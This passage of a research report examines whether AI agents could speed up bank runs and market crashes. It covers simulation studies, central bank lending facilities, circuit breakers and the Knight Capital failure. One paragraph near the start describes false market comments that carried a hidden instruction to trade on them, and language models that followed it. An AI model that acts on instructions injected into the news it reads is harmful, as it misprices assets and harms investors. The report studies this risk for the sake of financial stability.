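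Ross and colleagues also tested how similar behaviour affects a market. They mixed language-model traders with traders who bought and sold at random, and twice changed the asset's true value without warning. When the models had accurate information, acting alike helped keep the price close to the true value, and the price stayed closer the more models there were.

The researchers then showed every model the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times that of the random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, down from 100% when it saw a mixture of ordinary market comments.

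The false comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measured whether the models would follow instructions hidden in the news. Such instructions are a realistic danger for an agent that reads social media, but this is a separate problem from capability.

### Promises that kept depositors in place

Fu and colleagues also tested three ways to stop their simulated runs. In the first, the bank offered to pay selected depositors if they promised to stay. In the second, it asked for the same promise without payment, and depositors could leave after giving one round's notice. In the third, depositors formed a coalition whose members promised each other that they would stay and could leave only after three rounds. The researchers tried similar arrangements for the borrower and for a crowdfunding project that needed 14 of its 15 backers.

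| Arrangement | Bank survived | Borrower repaid its lenders | Project launched |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 17% | 77% |
| Paid promises | 54% | 51% | 97% |
| Unpaid promises | 71% | 63% | 86% |
| Coalition | 74% | 57% | 86% |

Paying depositors to stay helped the bank less than asking them to promise to stay without payment. The bank had to count each promised payment as a debt, which brought it closer to insolvency, so it made few offers, but it could ask every depositor for an unpaid promise.

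Timing mattered more than payment. When participants had committed more than 45% of the money within the first three rounds, 82% of simulations succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. Fu and colleagues attribute this to confidence, because depositors who see that others have committed are less inclined to leave. Their data give this explanation some support. With a coalition in place, depositors who had not joined put their chance of withdrawing at about 20%, but the figure rose towards 53% without any arrangement.

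But much of the effect is mechanical, because the software refused withdrawals from anyone who had made a promise. The bank fails when depositors withdraw 8.5 of its 15 units, so once about 6.5 units, or 43%, are locked in, the other depositors cannot make it fail until some of those promises end. That share is very close to the 45% above which most simulations succeeded. In a real run, a bank would need contracts that courts would enforce and payment systems that applied them immediately. It would also need large depositors to sign, and a company that has to pay wages on Friday might refuse.

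Coalitions saved the bank in all 25 simulations with the Chinese models and Claude Sonnet 5, but in only one of ten with OpenAI's models. Anyone designing such a scheme for AI agents would have to test it on the models that depositors use.

### Why the results differ

The type of AI system matters, since Q-learning programs and language models behaved differently in the same fund. A Q-learning program learns only from the payoffs it has received, so a streak of bad luck can permanently change its behaviour. A language model can calculate an average payoff it has never experienced, but it has to predict what others will do. A survey that asks firms only whether they use "AI" would miss this difference. Anand and colleagues recommend that regulators collect data on which types firms use and how they trained them.

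Instructions can matter just as much. A few lines of guidance took Hansen and Lee's models from never herding to herding almost half the time. The firm that deploys a model writes its instructions, so an authority that tests the same model with different wording may get a different result. A useful test would therefore use the firm's instructions.

Private readings helped language models coordinate in the fund game, while shared false comments misled them in the market game. Copying others also has different consequences in a market and a bank, because selling to a dealer does not change the asset that other traders hold, but withdrawing a deposit weakens the bank for those who remain. Models that ignore the crowd in a market might therefore still run on a bank.

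None of the five studies put different AI models in the same market or bank. Ross and colleagues compared models from several companies, but only by their separate answers, and each of their simulated markets contained one model alongside random traders. A mixture of models might be steadier, because some would buy or stay while others left. It might also be less stable, if a few models withdrew early and this led the rest to withdraw. Real depositors will rely on a mixture of AI models and people, so testing such a mixture is the most useful experiment missing from these studies.

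### What to ask of a test

Planners who want to know whether AI will move too fast for a rescue should first check whether an experiment tracks elapsed time and lets an authority respond while it runs.

| Study | How time passes | Response by an authority |
|---|---|---|
| Anand and colleagues | Everyone chooses once, at the same moment | None |
| Hansen and Lee | Traders take turns | None |
| Ross and colleagues | 100 rounds of no set length | None |
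| Fu and colleagues | Up to 12 rounds of no set length | None |
| Rajan and Ruaño | 50 rounds of about four hours each | Closure at a fixed level of withdrawals; scripted support for First Republic |

Even in the experiments where time passes, all investors or depositors act at the same pace, so a depositor who needs a second to decide has no advantage over one who needs an hour. These studies therefore provide no evidence for or against the forecast that crises will take minutes or the claim that faster investors make a run more likely. To test either, researchers would have to let quick and slow depositors compete for the same limited cash.

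Fu and colleagues' simulation could also include a central bank whose loan arrives in the second round in some trials and in the eighth in others, with depositors told the timing in advance. If they withdrew more in the first round when the loan was due later, that would support Danielsson and Uthemann's argument that slow rescues can cause runs. The change would need only a few lines of instructions and some accounting.

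Real stakes are harder to reproduce. In one test, Hansen and Lee told their models that profits were worth nothing, and in another that each unit of profit was worth £1m. The share of decisions that followed the private signal fell only from 97% to 95%. A finance director with £1m at risk would probably hesitate, ring a colleague or override the software. In a real crisis, the people with something at stake are those who set an agent's limits and can switch it off, and none of the simulations includes them.

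Results from only a few repetitions are also uncertain. A model that lost the bank in all five of its simulations could still save it as often as 43% of the time, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The results may also depend on the wording of the prompts and the age of the models. Some models in the herding experiment were already two years old by the time of the 2026 results, and their successors may not make the same mistakes.

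A bank can ask the same questions of a supplier that offers test results for its cash-management agent. It could ask the supplier to run the agent many times, with the bank's own instructions and payment limits, in a scenario where a false rumour is circulating and a central bank loan is several hours away. The supplier should report whether the agent tries to move money and, if so, when it first tries.

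### Project Logos

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is running *Project Logos* (2026) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will simulate a financial market in which language models act as portfolio managers, deciding how to divide money between investments.

The project will compare language models with managers that follow fixed rules, under the same controlled conditions. It aims to measure how the models interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints over time, and to find out what makes their decisions more or less alike. The partners also want a simulation that central banks can reuse. In June 2026, BIS listed the project as ongoing and had reported no results.

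Project Logos could help settle how similar AI investors are, which existing studies leave uncertain. Its stated plan covers investment portfolios but does not mention deposits or emergency lending, so an authority that wants to test its own response time would have to add both.

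## Choosing which support to commit in advance

In the earlier example, officials spent six of the eleven hours agreeing on a loan. A central bank can remove most of that delay by deciding before a crisis whom it will lend to, against which assets and on what terms. But it may then have promised money to a firm it should have refused.

### Discretionary, standing and triggered facilities

With a discretionary facility, officials deliberate on each case, as they did for Bear Stearns. A standing facility is open to eligible firms at any time on published terms. The main American example is the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve lends to individual banks against collateral. A triggered facility starts automatically when a condition officials set in advance is met, such as a 10% fall in bond prices.

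| | Discretionary | Standing | Triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Hours to days, mostly to reach agreement | Minutes to a day, depending on opening hours, approval and collateral | Seconds to minutes, if collateral and payment systems are ready |
| Cost | Little beforehand, but heavy losses if help comes late | Banks must prepare and pledge assets, and may hold less cash of their own | The same, plus false alarms and attempts to set off the trigger |
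| Legal basis | Often emergency powers | Ordinary lending powers | Ordinary powers may be enough for banks; other firms may need a new law |
| Who can stop it | Anyone whose consent the law requires | The central bank, by refusing a particular firm | Only the people the rules name |

US law distinguishes sharply between ordinary lending to banks and emergency lending. In a speech republished by the BIS, a Federal Reserve official described the discount window as "no-questions-asked" liquidity for eligible banks. Emergency programmes require "unusual and exigent circumstances". The Fed could probably automate loans to banks under its ordinary powers, but officials would still have to decide that circumstances were exceptional before the Fed could lend to hedge funds.

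Some limited facilities already have automatic triggers. For example, if a euro-area bank ends the day overdrawn at its central bank, the overdraft counts as a request for an overnight loan against collateral. None of the British or American facilities described below starts because a market price has moved. The Bank of England's *Market Operations Guide* lists one emergency facility as "triggered by the Bank", but this means officials decide when to open it.

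Standing facilities can also be slow. Through its standing repo operations, the Fed lends cash overnight to banks and securities dealers that sell it bonds and agree to buy them back the next day. The New York Fed's *FAQs* give two fifteen-minute windows for requests, at 8.15am and 1.30pm. A bank that misses the afternoon window has to wait eighteen and a half hours for the next one. Banks can submit discount window requests online, but Susan McLaughlin of Yale University said in American Banker's *Fed's Bowman* that this does not automate loan approval or speed up collateral allocation. The Bank of England's equivalent can pay out at any time during market hours, but it still relies on authorised signatories and manual forms. Saporta (2026) said in *Resilience and readiness across the Sterling Monetary Framework* that a new system would replace these in 2027.

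### How a promise can prevent a run

The small bank's depositors get £100 if they leave. If they stay, they get £104 if the bank survives and £80 if it fails. If every depositor believes that the central bank will lend whatever the bank needs to repay them, they expect £104 from staying, whatever the others do. Nobody then has a reason to leave, so the central bank never has to make the loan. The economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig set out this argument for deposit insurance in 1983.

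In July 2012, the president of the European Central Bank promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and in September the bank offered to buy unlimited amounts of the bonds of governments that accepted certain conditions. Italy's and Spain's borrowing costs fell, and the bank never bought a bond under the programme. Officials had kept the power to decide when to buy, so a promise can be credible without being automatic. However, depositors in a fast run may have only minutes to judge a promise, rather than the weeks that investors had in 2012.

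A promise of cash may also fail if depositors doubt the bank's future, as Credit Suisse's customers did.

Danielsson and Uthemann extend the argument to markets. If AI systems know that the central bank will intervene once prices fall by a certain amount, they will not coordinate on strategies that pay only if prices fall further. For example, a fund might sell a bond at £97, hoping to buy it back at £85. That plan fails if the central bank has promised to buy at £92. The argument is plausible for a promise to buy, but weaker for a promise to lend. A loan spares the borrower from having to sell, but other investors can keep selling and push the price below £92.

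### The trigger

Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that automatic support should start when market indicators reach set levels, but do not say which indicators. An authority could use falling prices, rapid withdrawals or a jump in the cost of overnight borrowing.

False alarms would be common even with a good indicator, because crises are so rare. An indicator that is wrong on only one ordinary trading day in 200 would produce about 54 false alarms in 43 years, the average gap between crises that Danielsson uses. If the facility only lends at rates above the usual market rate, few firms will borrow on a quiet day, so a false alarm will cost little. If the central bank buys bonds, it could spend billions supporting prices that were falling for good reason. An AI agent that watches for signs of strain might also treat the activation as one. Requiring two indicators to agree would reduce false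 alarms but delay help in some real crises.

Firms could also push prices to the trigger. Suppose a facility opens when bond prices have fallen by 8%, and they have already fallen by 7.5%. A fund sells £50m of bonds at half a per cent below the market price, losing £250,000, and the facility opens. The fund then borrows £1bn for 30 days at one percentage point below the private lending rate, saving about £820,000. Basing the trigger on average prices over an hour would make this more expensive, but the facility would also open later. Danielsson and Uthemann warn that private AI systems optimise against the rules they face, and a published trigger would be one of those rules.

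### Eligible firms

A facility only for banks would not have reached the pension schemes' funds whose selling drove the gilt crisis. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest that automatic support might have to include non-banks that are large in important markets.

Pension funds, insurers and LDI funds can apply in advance for access to a Bank of England facility that lends cash against gilts during severe disruption. Applicants normally need at least £2bn of gilts, according to the Bank's *Contingent Non-Bank Financial Institution Repo Facility (CNRF)*. Officials decide when to open the facility and set the price then, so firms that sign up early still cannot be sure they will be able to borrow.

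Few firms had signed up a year after applications opened in January 2025. The Bank of England's *Report on the Bank's official market operations March 2025–February 2026* (2026) records two participants, six applications in progress and interest from many more firms. Officials did not open the facility during that year. Risk.net's *Pension funds hesitate over BoE's buy-side repo facility* reported that pension funds were borrowing less than before and that the documentation put them off. A fund that has not signed up can't borrow when the facility opens, however quickly officials act. Hedge funds, whose selling amplified gilt price moves in 2026, are not eligible.

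A central bank that admits too many firms risks lending to companies that no supervisor has examined closely. In May 2026, the Federal Reserve proposed accounts that firms could use only for payments, and whose holders could not borrow from the discount window, according to RegAlert's *Regulation A* (2026).

### Collateral and haircuts

A haircut is the discount a lender applies to the value of collateral, in case it has to sell the assets for less. Its size can determine whether a bank survives a run.

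The hypothetical large bank has $15bn of cash and $100bn of deposits, $70bn of them uninsured. It now also pledges $80bn of loans and bonds to the central bank as pre-positioned collateral, which the central bank values in advance.

| Haircut | Central bank will lend | Cash plus loan | Compared with $70bn of uninsured deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $60bn | $75bn | $5bn to spare |
| 40% | $48bn | $63bn | $7bn short |

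At a 25% haircut, the bank could repay every uninsured depositor even if they all withdrew in the same minute. It could do this at haircuts up to just over 31%. At 40%, it would need to pledge nearly $12bn of extra assets. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, proposed in 2016 that all banks have enough cash and pre-positioned collateral to cover their deposits and short-term debts.

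Both haircuts are realistic. In February 2026 the Bank of England applied basic haircuts of 15–57% to pools of loans and 0.5–16.5% to government bonds. Haircuts also change. The Federal Reserve's *Updated Collateral Margins Including New Display Forthcoming* (2026) announced new haircuts from 1 July. If a central bank raised the haircut from 25% to 40% in the middle of a run, the bank could borrow $12bn less. The central bank could promise to keep haircuts fixed for 30 days, but would then risk losses if the assets fell in value.

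Only full cover rules out a run. Few runs are complete, and even with the $7bn gap the bank could withstand withdrawals by 90% of its uninsured depositors, which makes its strength 0.9 in Danielsson and Uthemann's model. If those depositors faced the same payoffs as the small bank's depositors, the run threshold would be at most 0.83, and they would stay. But if their AI systems all calculate the same gap from the same accounts, there is no longer a single threshold, and a run becomes possible again.

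The loan also has to arrive in time. At an outflow of $10bn an hour, the central bank has 90 minutes to approve the loan and pay out the first part.

### Price and cap

Walter Bagehot, the Victorian editor of *The Economist*, advised central banks to lend freely in a panic, against good security and at a high rate. The high rate discourages firms from borrowing when they could raise money elsewhere, but it may also make them wait too long. Saporta said that the Bank of England's discount window had been too expensive to play a practical role. In March 2026 the Bank cut the charge for loans against the riskiest eligible collateral from between 0.75 and 1.5 percentage points above its main interest rate to 0.5 points. For a £10bn loan lasting a week, this reduced the cost above the main rate from as much as £2.9m to about £1m. Both amounts are trivial to a bank that would otherwise fail, but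 the price matters more in the days before a run, when a treasurer is deciding whether to borrow early.

Reputation probably matters more than price when banks decide whether to borrow from the central bank. Banks fear that borrowing will make them look weak. Officials call this stigma. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if banks use the discount window only in bad times, "going to the window signals that things are really bad", according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). During the 2008 crisis, banks sometimes paid more for Fed loans at auction than they would have paid at the discount window. The Bank of England publishes total borrowing from its discount window only after five quarters and forbids banks to reveal their own borrowing. A triggered facility might reduce stigma by opening to every eligible firm at once.

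A cap on total lending limits the public's losses but can cause a run on the facility, because firms may borrow early for fear that others will use up the money. Separate limits for each firm are safer, because one bank's borrowing leaves the others with as much as before. The Fed's standing repo operations had a total limit of $500bn a day until officials removed it in December 2025 (New York Fed, 2025). Each firm can still request no more than $40bn against each type of security at each operation (New York Fed, *Statement Regarding Standing Overnight Repo Operations*, 2025). The Fed also stopped calling the arrangement a "facility", apparently to reduce stigma, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Liquidity Tool Gets a Rebrand After ‘Crisis of Confidence’* (2025). *Year end sees record borrowing from Fed’s standing repo operation* reported that borrowing reached a record at the end of December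 2025.

### Human override and expiry

Faulty price data could open a lending facility when there is no crisis, so somebody must be able to stop it. But every power to stop the lending weakens the promise to lend, because firms will allow for the chance that officials use it. A narrow power weakens it less. For example, the rules could give an official fifteen minutes to block a loan to a particular firm on grounds of fraud or insolvency, and the loan would go ahead if the official did not object. Closing the whole facility could require two senior officials to confirm that the data were wrong.

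Danielsson and Uthemann also suggest that the central bank's AI could carry out the best response, alone or with a human on the loop, instead of only comparing responses for officials. It might choose a better response than a fixed rule would. But firms could not know in advance what it would do, so this approach would lose much of the calming effect of a published promise.

The expiry date has a similar trade-off. Without one, emergency loans can keep a failing firm in business for years, but a fixed date may bring the panic back as it approaches. On 11 October 2022 the Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, told pension funds that the Bank would stop buying gilts in three days, and the pound fell. The Bank kept to its deadline, and the funds used the time to raise cash and reduce their borrowing. A firm deadline suits problems that borrowers can fix in the time allowed.

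### The American dispute over pre-positioned collateral

After Silicon Valley Bank failed to move its collateral to the Fed in time, American officials looked for ways to make banks prepare earlier. Michael Hsu, then acting head of the agency that supervises national banks, suggested requiring some banks to pre-position collateral. The ABA Banking Journal (2024) reported that Michelle Bowman, a Fed governor, called this a radical change with possible unintended consequences.

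By 2026 the debate had moved from requiring pre-positioning to rewarding it. The liquidity coverage ratio requires large banks to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of assumed withdrawals. In March, Bessent proposed counting some of a bank's unused borrowing capacity at the discount window towards this requirement. Regulators would cap the amount, and could base each bank's cap on how much it had used the window. Jonathan McKernan, a Treasury official, argued that the rules introduced after the 2008 crisis limit lending too much. Safe assets make up about 25% of large banks' balance sheets, up from 10% before the crisis, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Bowman, now the Fed's vice chair for supervision, has made similar criticisms. In a speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), she said the liquidity coverage ratio takes no account of how banks actually raise cash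 under stress.

A credit for collateral that banks have already pledged could leave a bank with less money for a run. Suppose regulators let the hypothetical bank count $5bn of its borrowing capacity, and it responds by turning $5bn of cash into new loans that it does not pledge. Its cover falls from $75bn to $70bn, with nothing to spare. If it pledges the new loans at a 25% haircut, its cover still falls, to $73.75bn. A requirement to pre-position collateral would instead increase cover.

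Koroes (2026) reported in *Former Richmond Fed chief to oppose discount window reform* that Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Fed, planned to argue that counting unused capacity would be "unwise". Bruegel's *Can US banks have it all?* (2026) suggested that the plan may be too generous to banks. In *Efficient and Effective Central Banking*, Barr (2026) objected to the related aim of shrinking the Fed's balance sheet and warned that many proposals for doing so would weaken banks' resilience.

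Regulators have also sent mixed signals about where banks should borrow. Kirkel and Xiao (2026), in *Fed fractures post-SVB consensus on emergency liquidity*, reported that new supervisory principles favoured funding from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which could not help Silicon Valley Bank in time, over preparing to use the Fed's discount window. The Fed has been studying how banks could position collateral to borrow from both it and the Home Loan Banks, according to American Banker's *Fed exploring Home Loan bank collateral interoperability*. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson*, reported in September that coordination between the two lenders was part of the Fed's continuing modernisation of the window.

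A Senate bill would require banks with more than $100bn of assets to take out a test loan every quarter, and those with $10bn–$100bn to do so every six months (Office of Senator Warner, *Discount Window Preparedness Act Bill Summary*, 2026). Test loans would show how long borrowing takes, which a bank can't learn from the value of its collateral. They might also make borrowing seem more normal, which Travis Hill, who chairs the deposit insurer, acknowledged was an unsolved problem (Ni, *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*, 2026).

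In October, *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window* (Bautzer, 2026) described the change to the liquidity rule as imminent, but regulators appear not to have published a proposal by early December.

### Deliberate vagueness about support

Central banks have traditionally avoided saying exactly whom they would rescue, a policy often called constructive ambiguity. Its supporters argue that a bank unsure of being rescued will hold more cash and take fewer risks. Officials also stay free to refuse an insolvent firm, and speculators have no published trigger to target.

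But vagueness does little to calm depositors. The small bank's depositors will stay only if they are at least 83% sure it will survive. If its survival depends on a rescue they think is 50% likely, they will leave. If hints from officials make them 90% sure, they will stay, but the bank's managers will probably be just as confident and have little reason to be careful. No level of doubt would both keep this bank's depositors calm and make its managers cautious.

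Investors can also guess wrong. After officials helped Bear Stearns, many investors expected them to save Lehman Brothers too, and the surprise made Lehman's bankruptcy more damaging. AI systems may be no better at guessing. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that officials like to keep their intentions ambiguous and that senior decision-makers change, so an AI system cannot learn from past data how an authority will respond next time. A published rule would give AI systems a reliable basis for predicting that response.

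Vagueness also favours the largest banks, because depositors assume that governments will not let them fail. In March 2023 many American companies moved their money from medium-sized banks to the biggest ones. An authority could reasonably publish exact rules for lending against good collateral and stay vague about whether it would rescue an insolvent firm.

### Moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the loss. If a bank earns 4% on cash and 7% on loans, it gains $300m a year by turning $10bn of cash into loans. Holding less cash would normally make it more vulnerable to a run, but if the central bank has promised to cover any run, the bank can take the extra profit without that worry.

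Collateral requirements partly address this objection. Suppose a bank must be able to cover all its uninsured deposits with cash and pre-positioned collateral. It attracts another $1bn of uninsured deposits, lends the money to businesses and pledges the loans. At a 40% haircut, the loans support only $600m of borrowing, so the bank must find $400m of cover elsewhere. It could keep more of the deposits in cash, or raise funding that cannot be withdrawn in a run, such as equity or long-term debt. The requirement therefore makes rapid growth through uninsured deposits expensive, which it was not for Silicon Valley Bank.

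The central bank can also charge for the promise. Between 2015 and 2022, Australian banks paid their central bank a yearly fee, initially 0.15% of the amount committed, for a commitment to lend to them against collateral. Regulators counted the commitment towards the liquidity coverage ratio because Australia had too few government bonds for its banks to hold. At 0.15%, a commitment of $55bn would cost the large hypothetical bank about $83m a year.

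Supporters of commitment can also reply that owners and managers still lose if their loans go bad, because the promise covers only a shortage of cash. This is true of owners, but uninsured depositors who are sure they can withdraw in time have no reason to check whether the bank is sound. Supporters can answer that depositors check poorly anyway. For example, Silicon Valley Bank disclosed its bond losses months before its customers ran. A discretionary system also creates moral hazard if banks expect a rescue, and it collects no fee in advance.

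These replies are convincing for a solvent bank with good collateral but much weaker for an insolvent one, because its owners have little left to lose.

### Automatic liquidity, human decisions on solvency

One compromise is to let software lend immediately against collateral that people have already valued, while officials decide whether the bank should survive. At an outflow of $10bn an hour, the large bank would lose all its uninsured deposits in seven hours, but the loan would keep it open. If the loan lasted at least until the next day, officials could spend the night examining the bank's assets and looking for a buyer.

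The loan would not make a weak bank strong. A speaker in the Atlanta Fed's *Policy Session One* (2024) described a bank that paid depositors nothing and held bonds yielding 3% when market rates were 5%. The bank made a profit as long as the deposits stayed, but if it had to replace them with central bank loans at 5%, it would lose two percentage points a year, or $1.1bn on $55bn.

Good collateral also does not remove the cost of lending to an insolvent bank. Suppose the large bank has $10bn of other assets besides its cash and collateral, and the $80bn of collateral turns out to be worth only $65bn. It then has $90bn of assets and $100bn of deposits. American rules rank insured and uninsured depositors equally, so who bears the loss depends on how officials handle the run.

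| | Loss to uninsured depositors | Loss to the deposit insurer | Loss to the central bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials close the bank before the run | $7bn | $3bn | None |
| Automatic loan lets all uninsured depositors leave | None | $10bn | None |

In the second case, the central bank recovers its $55bn loan from the collateral, so its accounts would not show the problem. The deposit insurer, and the other banks that fund it, would pay an extra $7bn because the loan arrived before anyone had checked whether the bank was solvent. American law addresses this danger: the Fed can owe the insurer compensation if it lends for more than five days to a bank with almost no capital left.

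People therefore need to mostly decide whether a bank is solvent before a run starts. The Bank of England already reviews borrowers' creditworthiness regularly, and Saporta said it would lend through its discount window only to a firm that it judged able to repay. An automatic facility could use a list of approved banks that supervisors update every week. Removing a bank from the list could start a run if the news leaked, so supervisors would be tempted to leave a doubtful bank on it. To avoid that choice, they should already be finding new capital for any bank they would refuse to lend to, arranging its sale or preparing to close it.

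## Halting trading, withdrawals and faulty AI systems

A loan arranged in advance gives officials time by making a bank's cash last longer. Halting sales or withdrawals also gives them time. An exchange can pause a whole market, a firm can shut down its own trading system, and a bank, fund or government can freeze withdrawals.

The value of a pause depends on who has to use it. Buyers with automated systems can place new orders within seconds. Engineers may need an hour to find a software fault. The negotiators in the rescues described earlier needed between one hour and five days. The standard halt on American stock markets lasts 15 minutes. That is long enough to bring in buyers and perhaps to spot an obvious error, but too short to arrange anything more complicated than J. P. Morgan's loan to the brokers.

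A halt can also hurt a firm that needs to sell. If an authority closed the bond market but let depositors keep withdrawing £2m an hour, the small bank would have only its £10m of cash to pay them. The cash would run out in five hours instead of fourteen and a half, unless the central bank lent against the bonds.

### American circuit breakers and March 2020

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading when prices move by a set amount. American exchanges adopted the first ones in 1988, after the Dow Jones share index fell 22.6% in one day the previous October. The current rules compare the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its previous day's close.

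| Fall in the S&P 500 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, if the fall comes before 3.25pm |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, if the fall comes before 3.25pm |
| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

The index fell far enough to stop trading on four days in March 2020, as investors reacted to the spread of Covid-19. The exchanges, with advisers from trading firms, reconstructed each halt in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

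| Date | Trading stopped | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9.34am | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9.35am | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9.30am, one second after opening | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12.56pm | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Each time, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call with other exchanges, regulators and clearing houses before the index had fallen 7%, and kept it open until every share was trading again. More than 9,000 shares and similar securities stopped trading on time. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which runs the main market in share-index futures, had no automatic link to the halt. Its staff heard the announcement on the call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later, after traders had exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts. Automated sellers that could switch at once to whichever market was still open might sell far more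 in that minute.

The index fell further after all four halts, but the MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market, because prices fluctuated less after trading resumed and every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. This evidence is limited because the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody can observe the same four days without a halt. In *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning and thought it would probably have coped without the halts.

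### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2.32pm on 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous, an American fund manager started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1bn. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% as many contracts as had been traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next. Heavy trading therefore made it sell faster, even when few buyers wanted to keep the contracts.

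In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every trade in these futures and found that the traders who usually buy from one investor and sell to another never held more than about 6,000 contracts between them. The fastest of these traders did not change their behaviour as prices fell, but they did not intend to hold anything like 75,000 contracts. By 2.45pm, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning.

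CME's system then stopped trading for five seconds. It does this when a chain of automatic sell orders is about to push the price outside a set range, in this case six index points, or roughly half a per cent. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders but not trade. An auction then matched the waiting orders at a single price, and prices steadied and began to recover. The selling program kept running until 2.51pm, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, so the recovery depended on giving buyers time to return rather than on stopping the seller.

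The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger, because the Dow fell about 9% and the first threshold was then 10%. The pause in futures trading did not cover individual shares. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading when prices moved sharply, and some then stayed out of the market. This was a sensible precaution for each firm, but their combined withdrawal removed buyers from the market. Between 2.40pm and 3pm, investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2.40pm levels. Some shares sold for a penny. Most prices had recovered by 3.08pm.

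The following month, American regulators approved a five-minute pause for any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Exchanges later replaced this with price bands that block trades too far from recent prices. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Buyers had no news to digest in 2010, but an investor deciding whether a bank is solvent needs much longer than five seconds.

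### China in January 2016 and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day, the index had fallen 5% by 1.12pm. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and within seven minutes the fall reached 7% and the market closed. On Thursday the index fell 5% in the first 12 minutes. About a minute after trading resumed, the fall reached 7%, so investors could trade for only about 13 minutes that day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said the rule had amplified volatility, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

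Many people blamed the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so bring it closer. The hedge fund described earlier shows why a sensible investor might do this. After a 2% fall in bond prices, it had £8m of its investors' money left and had to sell £18m of bonds. Suppose it will lose all £8m if it can't sell today. Selling immediately at an extra 1% discount costs £180,000, which is worth paying if the chance of the market closing for the day is above 2.25%, even if the fund expects prices to recover tomorrow. Its sale then makes a closure more likely for other investors.

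A 15-minute pause would threaten this fund much less than a closure until the next day. China set the threshold for closure just two percentage points beyond the one for a pause, so when trading resumed, investors had a strong reason to sell at once. American exchanges had already tried closely spaced thresholds. On 27 October 1997 the Dow fell 4.5% and trading stopped for half an hour. Within 24 minutes of reopening, the Dow's loss reached the next threshold, at about 7%, and the market closed for the day. The exchanges then moved the thresholds much further apart.

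*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the effect mathematically and compares the model with trading in S&P 500 futures between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached the threshold, volatility and trading increased and sharp falls became more likely, as the model predicted. But bad news has the same consequences, so the effect of the halt itself is hard to isolate.

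The Chinese rule began and ended abruptly, which gave Jian, Zhu and colleagues a useful comparison in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. They found that as the index neared the threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, while the chance of a further fall and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. Distance from the same threshold had no such effect in the weeks before the rule existed. Near the threshold, more traders wanted to deal immediately, but the supply of waiting orders did not increase to match. The study is detailed, but its sample is very small because the rule operated for only four trading days.

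The evidence against the effect comes mainly from March 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders held back from aggressive selling just before the halts. The exchanges' own review noted that the S&P 500 fell 6.1% on 11 March without reaching the 7% halt threshold, and 12.2% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold. But three of the four halts came within six minutes of opening, in response to overnight news, so traders had little time to rush to sell before them.

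The magnet effect is therefore most dangerous when the halt is long and the threshold is close to the fall on an ordinary bad day. Chen advises regulators to set wider thresholds in markets that normally move more, and to look for direct signs of disorder as well as a fall in price. CME's five-second pause already responded to one such sign, a shortage of buyers.

### Knight Capital and kill switches

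A market can work normally while one firm's system goes badly wrong. Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. In July 2012 it installed new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of them. That server still held an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched that program on. The old program could no longer count completed trades, so it would not stop sending orders when enough had been filled.

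When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders set the program off. Over the next 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades. It ended up with $3.5bn of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15bn that it did not own. It lost more than $460m, or about $10m a minute.

The US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the firm's response in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the unwanted positions growing in an account with a $2m limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to the system sending the orders. Engineers tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly,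 which activated the old program on those too.

Knight had people supervising its trading system but no procedure for deciding when to disconnect it. A market-wide circuit breaker probably would not have helped, because Knight's purchases and sales were almost equal, so their effects on an index would have roughly cancelled out.

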